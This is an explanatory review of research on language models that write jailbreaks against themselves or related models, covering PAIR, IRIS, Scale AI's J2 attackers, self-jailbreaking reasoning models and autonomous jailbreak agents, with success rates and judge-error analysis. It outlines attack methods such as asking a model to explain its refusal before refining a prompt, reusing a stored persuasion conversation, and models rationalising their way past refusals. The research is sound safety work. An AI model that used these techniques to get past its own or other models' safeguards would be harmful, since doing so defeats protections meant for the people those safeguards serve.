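# Language models that write jailbreaks for their own model family, and what tool use adds to the risk

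## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean for a model to write one against itself?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them on social media. Language models can also write jailbreaks, and an attacker can have a model write them to use against another copy of itself.

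A language model first learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection of writing. Developers then train it further on conversations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a chat model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. Refusal training, the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse, changes which replies are likely but doesn't reliably remove the model's ability to give the refused answer. A jailbreak is an attempt to use that remaining ability.

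Developers no longer train models only to refuse outright. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer itself is safe, so the model can give a partial or redirected answer where refusal training taught it to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift in other research and attributes it to evidence that safety built around refusals can be shallow and brittle. Models trained the newer way still withhold some content, which a jailbreak could try to extract.

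### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attack that submits an altered prompt P′ in place of a request P that the model refuses. The attack succeeds if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to make a system fail so that its developer can fix it. GPT-4 answered one of the unaltered requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. The altered versions got answers far more often, as the next part shows.

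The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a third party slipping instructions into the material the model reads, and compares it to phishing. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's email.

Injection matters most for agents. An agent is a model that takes steps in some environment, for example by browsing, looking things up and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds taking actions on a user's behalf. It does so through tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction that names a tool and the details to use it with; ordinary software then runs the code, sends the message or changes the record, and hands the result back to the model as more text to read. An injection can hide in that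 text. (Refusals that hold in a chat window don't always hold once the model has tools, which is a separate problem.)

People often confuse jailbreaks with injections, and Willison (2024) was already complaining about it in March 2024. A survey of injection techniques by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, gives the clearest distinction. Developers' published rules rank the sources of text a model reads. The model-maker's hard safety rules are at the top, user messages are somewhere in the middle, and web pages and tool results have no authority. A jailbreak attacks the rules at the top, while an injection tries to make the model treat lower-ranked text as a trusted instruction. Neither category contains the other. Tricking a translation tool into writing code is an injection, even though it breaks no safety rule. Using role-play to coax forbidden content out of a bare model is only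 a jailbreak, because there are no operator's instructions to override.

The split between user and third party is a rule of thumb, though. Damianakis and Psounis also recognise "direct" injection, in which the user overrides an application's instructions. The attacks can also combine. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an injection that hijacks an agent may then cause unsafe tool use.

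### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work at all.

One reason jailbreaks work is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One family of attacks dictates how the reply must begin. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be very unlikely to follow that opening. This got GPT-4 to answer 22% of the 32 requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which is decent evidence that the attack worked because of the opening.

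The other is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is text in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable because it could read the encoded requests. It answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them and answered 3%.

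Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't help, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a bigger model has more abilities for safety training to miss. Patching known attacks also has limits. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, since every role-play attack on it failed, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on the same model.

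Both explanations were hypotheses about closed models, now more than three years old, whose training Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect. Later work fits the second explanation fairly well. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), student systems imitated either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in customer-records work done by a language-model agent. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on tasks from the training set, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

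Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing that direction largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga. Exploiting this requires access to the model's internals, which someone who can only send prompts doesn't have. The finding still suggests that refusal is fragile because it occupies so little of the model.

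### Attacker, target and judge

Finding a gap by hand takes patience and some imagination. To automate the search you need three roles. An attacker model writes the jailbreak, a target model receives it, and a judge model decides whether the reply counts as a success. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built an early version called PAIR, and its loop is simple:

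1. The attacker has an objective in its instructions and proposes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and scores them.
4. If the attempt failed, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker, which assesses what happened and writes a revised prompt.

PAIR doesn't require access to the target's internals. For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so they made at most 90 queries. When the attacker was Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, PAIR jailbroke the open model Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, GPT-4 on 48%, Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none.

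The judge is a weak point. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority view of three human experts. GPT-4's verdicts matched the humans' most often, 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, made that mistake with only 7% of them but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to overcounting them, so the PAIR figures above are probably too low.

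When Mixtral writes jailbreaks for GPT-4, it attacks an unrelated model. In a self-attack, the attacker and the target are copies of the same model. An attack on a sibling model falls between these two cases. The sibling is either another model in the same developer's family or the same model behind different safeguards.

Who writes an attack and where it is developed are separate questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an attack "direct" if it was developed on the system it is finally tested on, and a "transfer" attack if it was developed on a different one. A self-attack can be either. In a transfer attack, for instance, the attacker might develop a prompt on a copy of the model with weak safeguards and then use it on the guarded version.

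The two copies in a self-attack share the same weights, the billions of numbers set by training, but they don't share a conversation. A model's reply depends on both its weights and the text it is given. In a PAIR-style loop, the attacking copy is given the objective, its instructions and a record of every failed attempt in that conversation, while the target copy is given only the latest candidate prompt. So one copy can agree to help while the other keeps refusing. Getting the attacker to cooperate is a separate task, which researchers at Scale AI accomplished by jailbreaking the attacker first.

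The copies also exchange nothing but text, and the attacking copy can't inspect its weights to find its own weak spots. Because the two share weights, though, the target might have the same gaps as the attacker and perhaps treat the same phrasings as innocent. That similarity could make a model dangerous to models like itself, but this is a conjecture that needs an experiment.

One early result is a reason not to assume that a model's attacks work best against itself. Wei and colleagues expected an arms race in which models generate attacks on their own safety mechanisms, and they automated part of one such attack by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in a request so that they could be disguised. The attack worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 32 requests and GPT-4 did only one step of the attack.

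### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers in this field report nearly every result as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate usually counts requests rather than attempts. If an attacker tries a request 100 times and one try works, that request counts as a success, just as it would if the first try had worked.

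The number of tries therefore matters enormously. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The middle column of the table works this out for p = 1%.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
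| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try will almost certainly work at least once in 500 tries, so allowing more tries can raise an attack's reported success rate without making the attack any better. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a comparison published by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. Huang's attack was allowed 392 responses per request, while the rival was allowed one.

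In real attacks, p varies between requests, and attempts aren't independent. In the right-hand column, the average chance of success on a first attempt is still 1%, but half the requests never succeed, so the success rate levels off at 50%. Attackers also adapt. In a loop like PAIR, each prompt builds on the last failure, so the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns, or stay near zero while it keeps refining a bad idea. The formula is useful for showing why the number of attempts matters, but it is a poor way to predict what a given attacker will achieve.

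Repeating a harmful request can sometimes get a model to comply, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and at an ordinary randomness setting. None of the requests had worked on a single try. After 100 tries, 50% had succeeded at least once according to a judge that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. A jailbreak that needs 100 attempts should therefore be credited for its wording only if it succeeds more often than the original requests do in 100 attempts.

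More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. By the same formula, a judge that marks 1% of failed replies as successes will report at least one success on 63% of requests after 100 failed tries at each. Cruder judges make more mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, attacks that translated the request into less common languages had a 96% success rate across three models, compared with 2.7% under the stricter judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring had only translated the request back into English.

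One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested is the simplest kind of self-attack, in which the target model rewrites the harmful request and checks its own replies for refusals. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 16% of requests with a single search and on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. If all requests were equally hard, five independent searches with a 16% success rate would together succeed on about 58%, so the extra searches could explain most of the gap. With Qwen3-8B as both attacker and target, the self-attack succeeded on all 50 requests by the refusal-phrase count, but on only two by the stricter judge.

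## How can a model that refuses to write jailbreaks be brought to write them?

Models with strong refusal training tend to refuse requests for jailbreaks, as they do other harmful requests, so anyone who wants to use one as an attacker first has to get past that refusal. Early researchers on automated attacks mostly avoided the problem by choosing attacker models that refused little or nothing.

### Attackers with nothing to refuse

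*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to find questions that would make a chatbot say offensive things, because paying people to find them was expensive. The chatbot ran on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and Gopher also wrote the test questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive language, judged the chatbot's answers.

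Gopher wrote half a million conversation-opening questions this way without being shown any examples. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or more than 18,000. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. This raised the rate above 40% but made the attacker repetitive. 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept varying one successful question. With a heavier penalty for departing from its original behavior, the attacker wrote questions about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human adversaries.

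In the simplest version of the experiment, the attacker and chatbot had the same weights and differed only in their prompts, so this was a kind of self-attack. But Gopher had been trained only to predict text, so neither copy had refusal training to overcome. Most of the questions also weren't disguised requests for forbidden content. The judge rated only 2.3% of the half-million questions as offensive in themselves, compared with 36% of the human adversaries' questions. Perez and colleagues showed that a model can find many of its own failures, but they didn't test whether a model trained to refuse would take part.

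The PAIR loop came a year later, and Chao and colleagues designed it so that any model that accepts ordinary queries could be the attacker or the target. Rival methods such as GCG used the target's internals to search for character strings that would defeat its refusals. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG. Twenty queries is on the favourable side, since PAIR averaged about 40 against GPT-4 and 47 against GPT-4 Turbo in a later comparison on 50 requests.

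Chao and colleagues mostly used open models as attackers, which was typical of the period. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers commonly used open-weight or privately uncensored attackers because the strongest models refused to help. This left out the most capable models, which would probably have made the best attackers.

### GPT-4 against GPT-4

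Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, gave both roles to one refusal-trained model. They called their method IRIS, and it works like this:

1. The target receives the harmful request. If its reply is shorter than 20 words, IRIS treats the reply as a refusal.
2. After a refusal, IRIS asks the same model, now as attacker, to explain why the attempt failed.
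3. IRIS then asks it to modify the prompt, and sends the new version to the target. This can go on for four rounds.
4. Once the target gives a longer reply, IRIS asks it to rate how harmful that reply is from 1 to 5, and to rewrite it so that it would score a 5.

Ramesh and colleagues found that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 tended to refuse immediately when asked outright to improve a failed harmful prompt. First asking them to explain why the prompt had been refused prevented this. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test why, but one plausible reason is that explaining a refusal is harmless, and once the explanation is in the conversation, a revised prompt looks like the natural next thing to write.

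Each round takes three queries and the final rewrite takes one more, so an IRIS attack uses at most 13. On 50 harmful requests, IRIS succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4, with an average of 6.7 queries, and 92% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, with an average of 5.3. A human annotator judged the answers. TAP, a branching variant of PAIR, had success rates of 74% and 76% on the same two models, with more than 20 queries each. On a separate set of 100 requests, IRIS succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and 95% against GPT-4o.

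These are high success rates, but "GPT-4 jailbreaks itself" is a generous description of how IRIS achieved them. Only the second and third steps have the model writing a jailbreak. When Ramesh and colleagues counted the reply to the refined prompt as the final answer and skipped the rewriting step, success fell to 68% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4 Turbo, even with two independent tries at each request. They also ran the rewriting step on its own, giving it text that no jailbreak had produced:

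| Text that the target had to rate and rewrite | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a refined prompt (full IRIS) | 98% | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| A harmless reply to the request | 50% | 80% | 14% | 0% |
| Irrelevant text | 44% | 74% | 8% | 0% |
| A stock refusal | 58% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the attack's success against the April version of GPT-4 Turbo came from the rewriting instruction, which a person wrote. That instruction succeeded on 74% of requests even when the text to be improved was unrelated to them. The January version is better evidence of self-attack, because the rewriting step rarely worked on it unless the text to be improved was a reply to one of the model's own refined prompts.

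The results in the Claude column come from prompts refined by GPT-4 Turbo, not from a self-attack, because Claude 3 models were robust to the refinement step. IRIS also worked better with more capable models. It succeeded on 18% of requests with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 94% with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this difference to larger models being better at following the method's instructions.

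Refined prompts worked less often on a closely related model than on the original one. Prompts from GPT-4 worked on GPT-4 Turbo 78% of the time, and prompts from GPT-4 Turbo worked on GPT-4 76% of the time. This drop is hard to interpret because IRIS had revised each prompt until the original model stopped refusing it, and a prompt selected that way will tend to do worse on any other model, whoever wrote it.

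### Persuading a model to be a red-teamer

IRIS gets a model to cooperate one request at a time. Kritz and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, wanted an attacker that would stay cooperative across many requests and could hold a conversation with its target. So they jailbroke the attacker first, and they call the result a J2 attacker, short for "jailbreaking to jailbreak".

A human red-teamer first persuades a refusal-trained model to help with red-teaming. The researchers save that conversation and place it at the start of every later attack, so the model always begins with a history in which it has already agreed, and the persuasion has to work only once. Kritz and colleagues developed their conversation on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reused it on other companies' models.

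The attacker then works in cycles. It plans an approach, either one of its own or one from a list that experienced human red-teamers wrote. It then attacks, in a conversation of several turns in which it reads each reply before writing the next message. Afterwards it holds a debrief, reviewing what happened and deciding whether it could do better. If L is the stored conversation and C₁, C₂ and so on are the completed cycles, the attacker begins cycle i + 1 with this in front of it:

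L, C₁, C₂, …, Cᵢ

Nothing in the model's weights changes between cycles. Any improvement comes from having the record of earlier failures in the conversation.

That record matters a lot. In the May 2025 version of the paper, no attacker produced a useful attack against GPT-4o in its first cycle. Most needed at least six cycles to become useful, and gains were smaller after that. Longer conversations with the target helped only up to a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with six turns per attack and Gemini 1.5 Pro with three. With more turns, both tended to lose track of the goal and wander off topic.

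### Relapses and false successes

A model may stop cooperating despite a stored agreement. Kritz and colleagues tried their persuasion on 12 other models and versions, and it worked on 10. They used a fairly low bar for success, which was that a model agreed to try and then produced some jailbreak prompts aimed at GPT-4o.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at a very high rate and did not become a usable attacker. The procedure includes a step for when the attacker goes back on its agreement, which Kritz and colleagues call "regret". Even when this version agreed again after that step, it often returned to refusing a turn or two later. OpenAI's o3 also relapsed, but usually after the target had already replied and the attack was over, so it remained a usable attacker.

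DeepSeek-R1 refused because, as its written reasoning showed, it misread the task as a request to carry out the harmful behaviour itself. This was more a misunderstanding than a safeguard, and a different opening conversation might well fix it. GPT-4o agreed readily but wrote poor attacks, which Kritz and colleagues suspect may be partly the fault of the instructions they gave it. The target in that test was also GPT-4o, so this was a failed attempt to jailbreak its own model.

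The attackers were also unreliable judges of their own work. At the end of each cycle, the attacker scores itself out of five and stops if it awards full marks and sees no room for improvement. If it mistakes a vague or evasive reply for a success, it stops too early and reports a jailbreak that never happened. According to *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a summary on Scale AI's website, an outside GPT-4o judge reduces these false positives by giving the attacker a report to read before it scores itself.

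An attacker that sees a judge's verdicts can learn to get passing verdicts without producing a working jailbreak. Kritz and colleagues therefore added a second judge whose instructions and verdicts the attacker never sees, and while tuning the method they counted a jailbreak only if both judges agreed. The hidden judge's instructions warn that attackers may, in rare cases, fake comments from a judge. For the results in the newer version, they used o3 as the final judge because they had found that GPT-4o agreed less well with humans.

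The judges also had to separate the target's contribution from the attacker's. The judge that reported back to the attacker had to count an attempt as a failure if the attacker supplied the harmful content and the target only repeated it. This distinction matters more here than in earlier methods because a capable attacker writing at length can easily put the answer into its own question.

### How well the attackers did

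Kritz and colleagues tested the attackers on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The results table in the first version of the paper, from February 2025, gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Against GPT-4o | Against its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 91.0% | 14.5% |

The abstract of that version swaps the two GPT-4o figures, and Scale AI's page about the paper repeats the error. The figures differ by only two points, so the swap doesn't affect the argument. The last column does affect it, since Gemini jailbroke a copy of itself on 182 of the 200 requests, whereas Sonnet did so on 29.

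By May 2025 there were stronger attackers to try. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5% against GPT-4o, about level with the 98% that Scale AI reports for human red-teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful of these attackers was o3, at 60.5%. Models that reason at length before answering made better attackers in general, and they improved faster from cycle to cycle. (Other researchers have since dispensed with the persuasion and simply instructed reasoning models to attack.)

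The attackers in these tests had many attempts and some human help. Each started with ten cycles of its own ideas. If those failed, it tried eight strategies written by human red-teamers, with up to ten cycles for each. With 90 cycles per request and six turns per cycle, the target could receive 540 messages before the attacker gave up. PAIR allowed 90 messages. Kritz and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank J2 against other methods, and they took several of those methods' results from other papers. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of those methods still did better than any J2 attacker.

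Outsiders also can't check the persuasion step, because Scale AI published the procedure but kept the opening conversation private to prevent misuse. That's reasonable, but it makes the most important step the hardest to reproduce. Kritz and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since they reused a conversation written for one model on all the others.

### Does unlocking the attacker unlock everything else?

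Kritz and colleagues argue that jailbreaking a model for every kind of harmful request is hard, but that an adversary only needs to defeat the safeguard against helping with red-teaming. The unlocked copy can then find a separate jailbreak for each harmful request. If they are right, a developer could guard every dangerous topic carefully and still leave the model vulnerable through requests for red-teaming help.

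Part of the appeal is economic. Suppose a person needs effort h to jailbreak a model directly for one request. The indirect route costs effort F once, to persuade the attacker, and then c for each request it works on. If the attacker succeeds on a share s of n requests, the cost per success is

(F/n + c) / s

As n grows, the one-off cost F/n approaches zero, and the indirect route is cheaper whenever c/s is less than h. A model's time costs far less than a skilled person's, so c is probably much smaller than h. Whether the indirect route is cheaper then depends almost entirely on s.

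The argument works for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where s was 91% and one successful persuasion gave the adversary almost the entire benchmark. With Sonnet, s was 14.5%, so each success took about seven requests' worth of effort. The larger problem for the adversary is that the attacks failed on the other 171 requests, however little effort each one took.

The argument holds only if willingness to red-team is less well guarded than the harmful behaviour. If it's the other way round, as it may have been for the June 2024 Sonnet, the adversary would do better to attack the behaviour directly. The attacker must also be good enough to beat the target's remaining safeguards, which can be strong even in a model that readily agrees to attack them. A human had talked the October version into red-teaming, and it was good at it, reaching 91% against GPT-4o, but it still failed on most requests to its own copy.

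o3 later achieved a 60.5% success rate against Sonnet, which suggests that a better attacker could succeed on many of the requests Sonnet had resisted. The two versions of the paper used different judges, however, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. This result also doesn't show that a model can be turned against itself, because o3 is a newer model from another company. When a model attacks itself, a developer who improves the model may strengthen both the attack and the defense.

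Kritz and colleagues tried to measure whether attackers or safeguards are improving faster. They took 50 HarmBench requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other illegal acts, and had each model attack itself for up to ten cycles using only its own ideas. Over the 12 months to spring 2025, the self-attack success rate rose by 28% for Claude models, 66% for Gemini models and 66% for OpenAI's. This is the paper's best evidence that the problem is growing, but the rate is hard to interpret because it can rise when the attacker gets better or when the safeguards get worse. Kritz and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean a robust target or an incompetent attacker. GPT-4o, for example, was bad at attacking itself, but nearly every other model could jailbreak it easily.

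Developers leave willingness to red-team less well guarded, probably because red-teaming is legitimate work and professional red-teamers want models to help. A prompt that might fool another model is also less obviously harmful than instructions for a weapon. Training a model to refuse all such work, as the June Sonnet nearly did, would close the indirect route but make the model useless to its own developer's testers.

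### Reasoning models that argue themselves out of refusing

The methods described so far all require someone to set up an attack. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found models that override their own refusals when a user simply asks a harmful question. The models do this in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' card details might note that this is illegal, then suppose that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user never said so, and then answer.

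Yong and Bach studied open models that other developers had trained further on mathematics, code or puzzles to improve their reasoning. None of that training was meant to affect safety. They gave the models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark. The original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. After reasoning training, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. The threshold for "unsafe" was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these figures include some fairly mild answers, but the threshold was the same before and after training.

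The pattern appeared in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, from several families, and after different kinds of training. A thousand training examples were enough to produce it in the s1.1 series. Yong and Bach searched those examples for the most common phrases in the models' excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The models evidently hadn't copied the habit from their reasoning examples.

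The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal before justifying an answer. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the same requests were safe, the models classified 95–99% of them correctly.

To find out what had changed, Yong and Bach examined the internals of the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Arditi and colleagues had used a similar approach to find a direction for refusal, but Yong and Bach looked for two directions, one that tracks how inclined the model is to comply and one that tracks how harmful it judges the request to be. In one case they followed sentence by sentence, the model's excuses lowered the harmfulness measure and raised the compliance measure. When they artificially raised the harmfulness measure again after an excuse, refusals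 returned. This is reasonably good evidence that the excuses affect whether the model complies, and don't just follow a decision it has already reached.

The excuses can't be the whole explanation, though. They appeared in only 20–60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The compliance measure was also high at the end of the user's request, before the model had written any reasoning. Reasoning training seems to have made the model more compliant from the outset, and the excuses made it even more so.

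Self-jailbreaking in this sense differs from a self-attack in that it involves one copy of the model and one conversation, and nobody has given the model the goal of defeating a safeguard. The model reads its own excuses as part of its reasoning, so there is no separate target that can refuse them, as there is in a J2 attack. The remedy also differs. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability. This repairs damage done by careless further training, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand an attacker who repeatedly tries new prompts.

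Yong and Bach found that the sentences a model writes while talking itself into complying with a request can also jailbreak other models. Many of these sentences resemble tactics that human attackers already use, such as claiming a professional purpose or calling the question fictional. A model can evidently write persuasive jailbreak material without anyone getting it to act as an attacker.

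## Do reasoning models write attacks when simply told to?

Some reasoning models write attacks when simply told to. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models one set of written instructions and no further guidance. All four tried to write attacks, and three were good at it. Kritz and colleagues, by contrast, had to persuade their attacker models to help.

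### Four attackers and nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini also attacked itself. Each experiment ran like this:

1. The attacker's instructions contain one of 70 harmful requests, ten from each of seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons. The target never receives the request in that form.
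2. After a neutral greeting, the two models talk for ten turns. The target can read the whole conversation but not the attacker's private reasoning.
3. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) score every reply from 0 to 5. They give a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

Nobody intervenes once the conversation starts. With every attacker, target, request and turn, that makes 25,200 replies to score.

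The attackers got somewhat more guidance than "simply told to" suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues gave them instructions, refined through extensive testing, on how to handle a conversation of several turns, what to do after a refusal and which persuasive strategies to consider. When the researchers cut these down to a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker didn't seem able to do it. With the full instructions, the attackers used flattery in about 85% of their messages and asked many supposedly educational questions. Most of their strategies matched those in the instructions, and they added little of their own.

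So a person still did part of the planning, but anyone with a copy of the instructions can reuse them. Hagendorff and colleagues are mostly right that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts.

### What the 97% counts

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each pairing produced ten replies per request, so every request had 360 chances to succeed.

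The 97% figure doesn't mean that 97% of attempts worked. Cybercrime requests had the highest rate of top-scoring replies, at only 7.89%, and the rate for drugs was 2.31%. These rates understate the attacks' success, because an attacker spends its early turns on harmless questions and may stop once it has what it wanted.

Most of the headline also comes from one weak target. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 63 of the requests, so the other eight targets together added only five more. The results for each attacker are more informative:

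| Attacker | Requests that succeeded against at least one target | Average harm score, all replies | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.85 | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 2.19 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 1.70 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 32% |

The targets varied even more. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two requests (2.86%), although four attackers each had ten turns to get one. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 23 requests and o4-mini on 24, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 50 each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B.

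As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 again did worst, but only three of its answers (4.28%) received the highest harm score. Comparing the two results somewhat overstates the attackers' effect, because each target had far more chances to give a harmful answer in the conversations than in the control.

Another control deals with that problem better. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before it replies, and had it attack all nine targets with ten randomly chosen requests. Only four of the 900 replies got the top score. V3 had as many turns as the reasoning models, so the number of tries can't explain their success. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so R1's much better results are decent evidence that reasoning training helped. However, the control tested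 only one non-reasoning attacker on only ten requests.

### Attackers that stopped, persisted or gave themselves away

DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded. Sometimes it recognised that the target had given a harmful answer and withdrew, citing ethical or safety constraints, but by then the answer was already in the conversation. At other times it summarised what the target had told it. R1's results also support the idea that a different opening could have prevented its failure in Kritz and colleagues' tests.

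Gemini 2.5 Flash typically got one harmful answer, thanked the target and asked nothing more. This may be why it drew the fewest refusals of the four attackers but still had fewer successes than R1 or Grok 3 Mini. The judges scored a harmful answer below 5 if it lacked full practical detail.

Once a target had begun to produce harmful content, Grok 3 Mini kept asking for deeper explanations and practical applications, and its harm scores stayed high or rose until the end. This is probably the most dangerous behaviour of the four when an attacker wants usable instructions, even though R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

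Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker, but its failures don't look much like refusals to take part. Despite instructions to keep its strategy hidden, it tended to tell the target which questions it planned to ask and why, and the target could then refuse. It also got confused about its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

### Attacks within the same family

Four of the 36 pairings matched an attacker with itself or a closely related model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, has the same main figures as the journal version and compares the pairings by peak score, which is the highest score in each conversation, averaged over the 70 requests.

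Some attackers scored highly against models from their own family, but this alone doesn't suggest that a model has a special advantage over its family. The same attackers did about as well against GPT-4o, which isn't related to any of them. The three strong attackers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, often averaged above 4.5 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. R1 was one of the attackers that did well against DeepSeek-V3, and Grok 3 Mini had high peak scores against Grok 3.

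The clearest counterexample is Qwen3 235B, which rarely averaged above 2 against any target, including its smaller relative Qwen3 30B. Yet Qwen3 30B gave top-scoring answers to 50 requests across all four attackers. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only nine requests against all its targets combined, so for at least 41 of those 50, only attackers from other companies succeeded. Being related to the target didn't make up for Qwen3 235B announcing its plans.

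When Gemini attacked itself, it was also one of the three judges, which complicates the result. A model might miss harm in an answer that it would have written itself, or overrate its own attack, though the other two judges limit how much this could matter.

### How much the judges' disagreements matter

The judges agreed only moderately. Hagendorff and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two judges give the same score to a share p of the replies, and chance would lead us to expect a share c, then

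κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The judges' mean kappa was 0.516, about halfway between chance-level agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). A measure that also gives credit for close scores was much higher, at 0.883, so the judges evidently agreed on roughly how harmful a reply was more often than on its exact score. This matters because the headline result depends entirely on whether a reply scored exactly 5.

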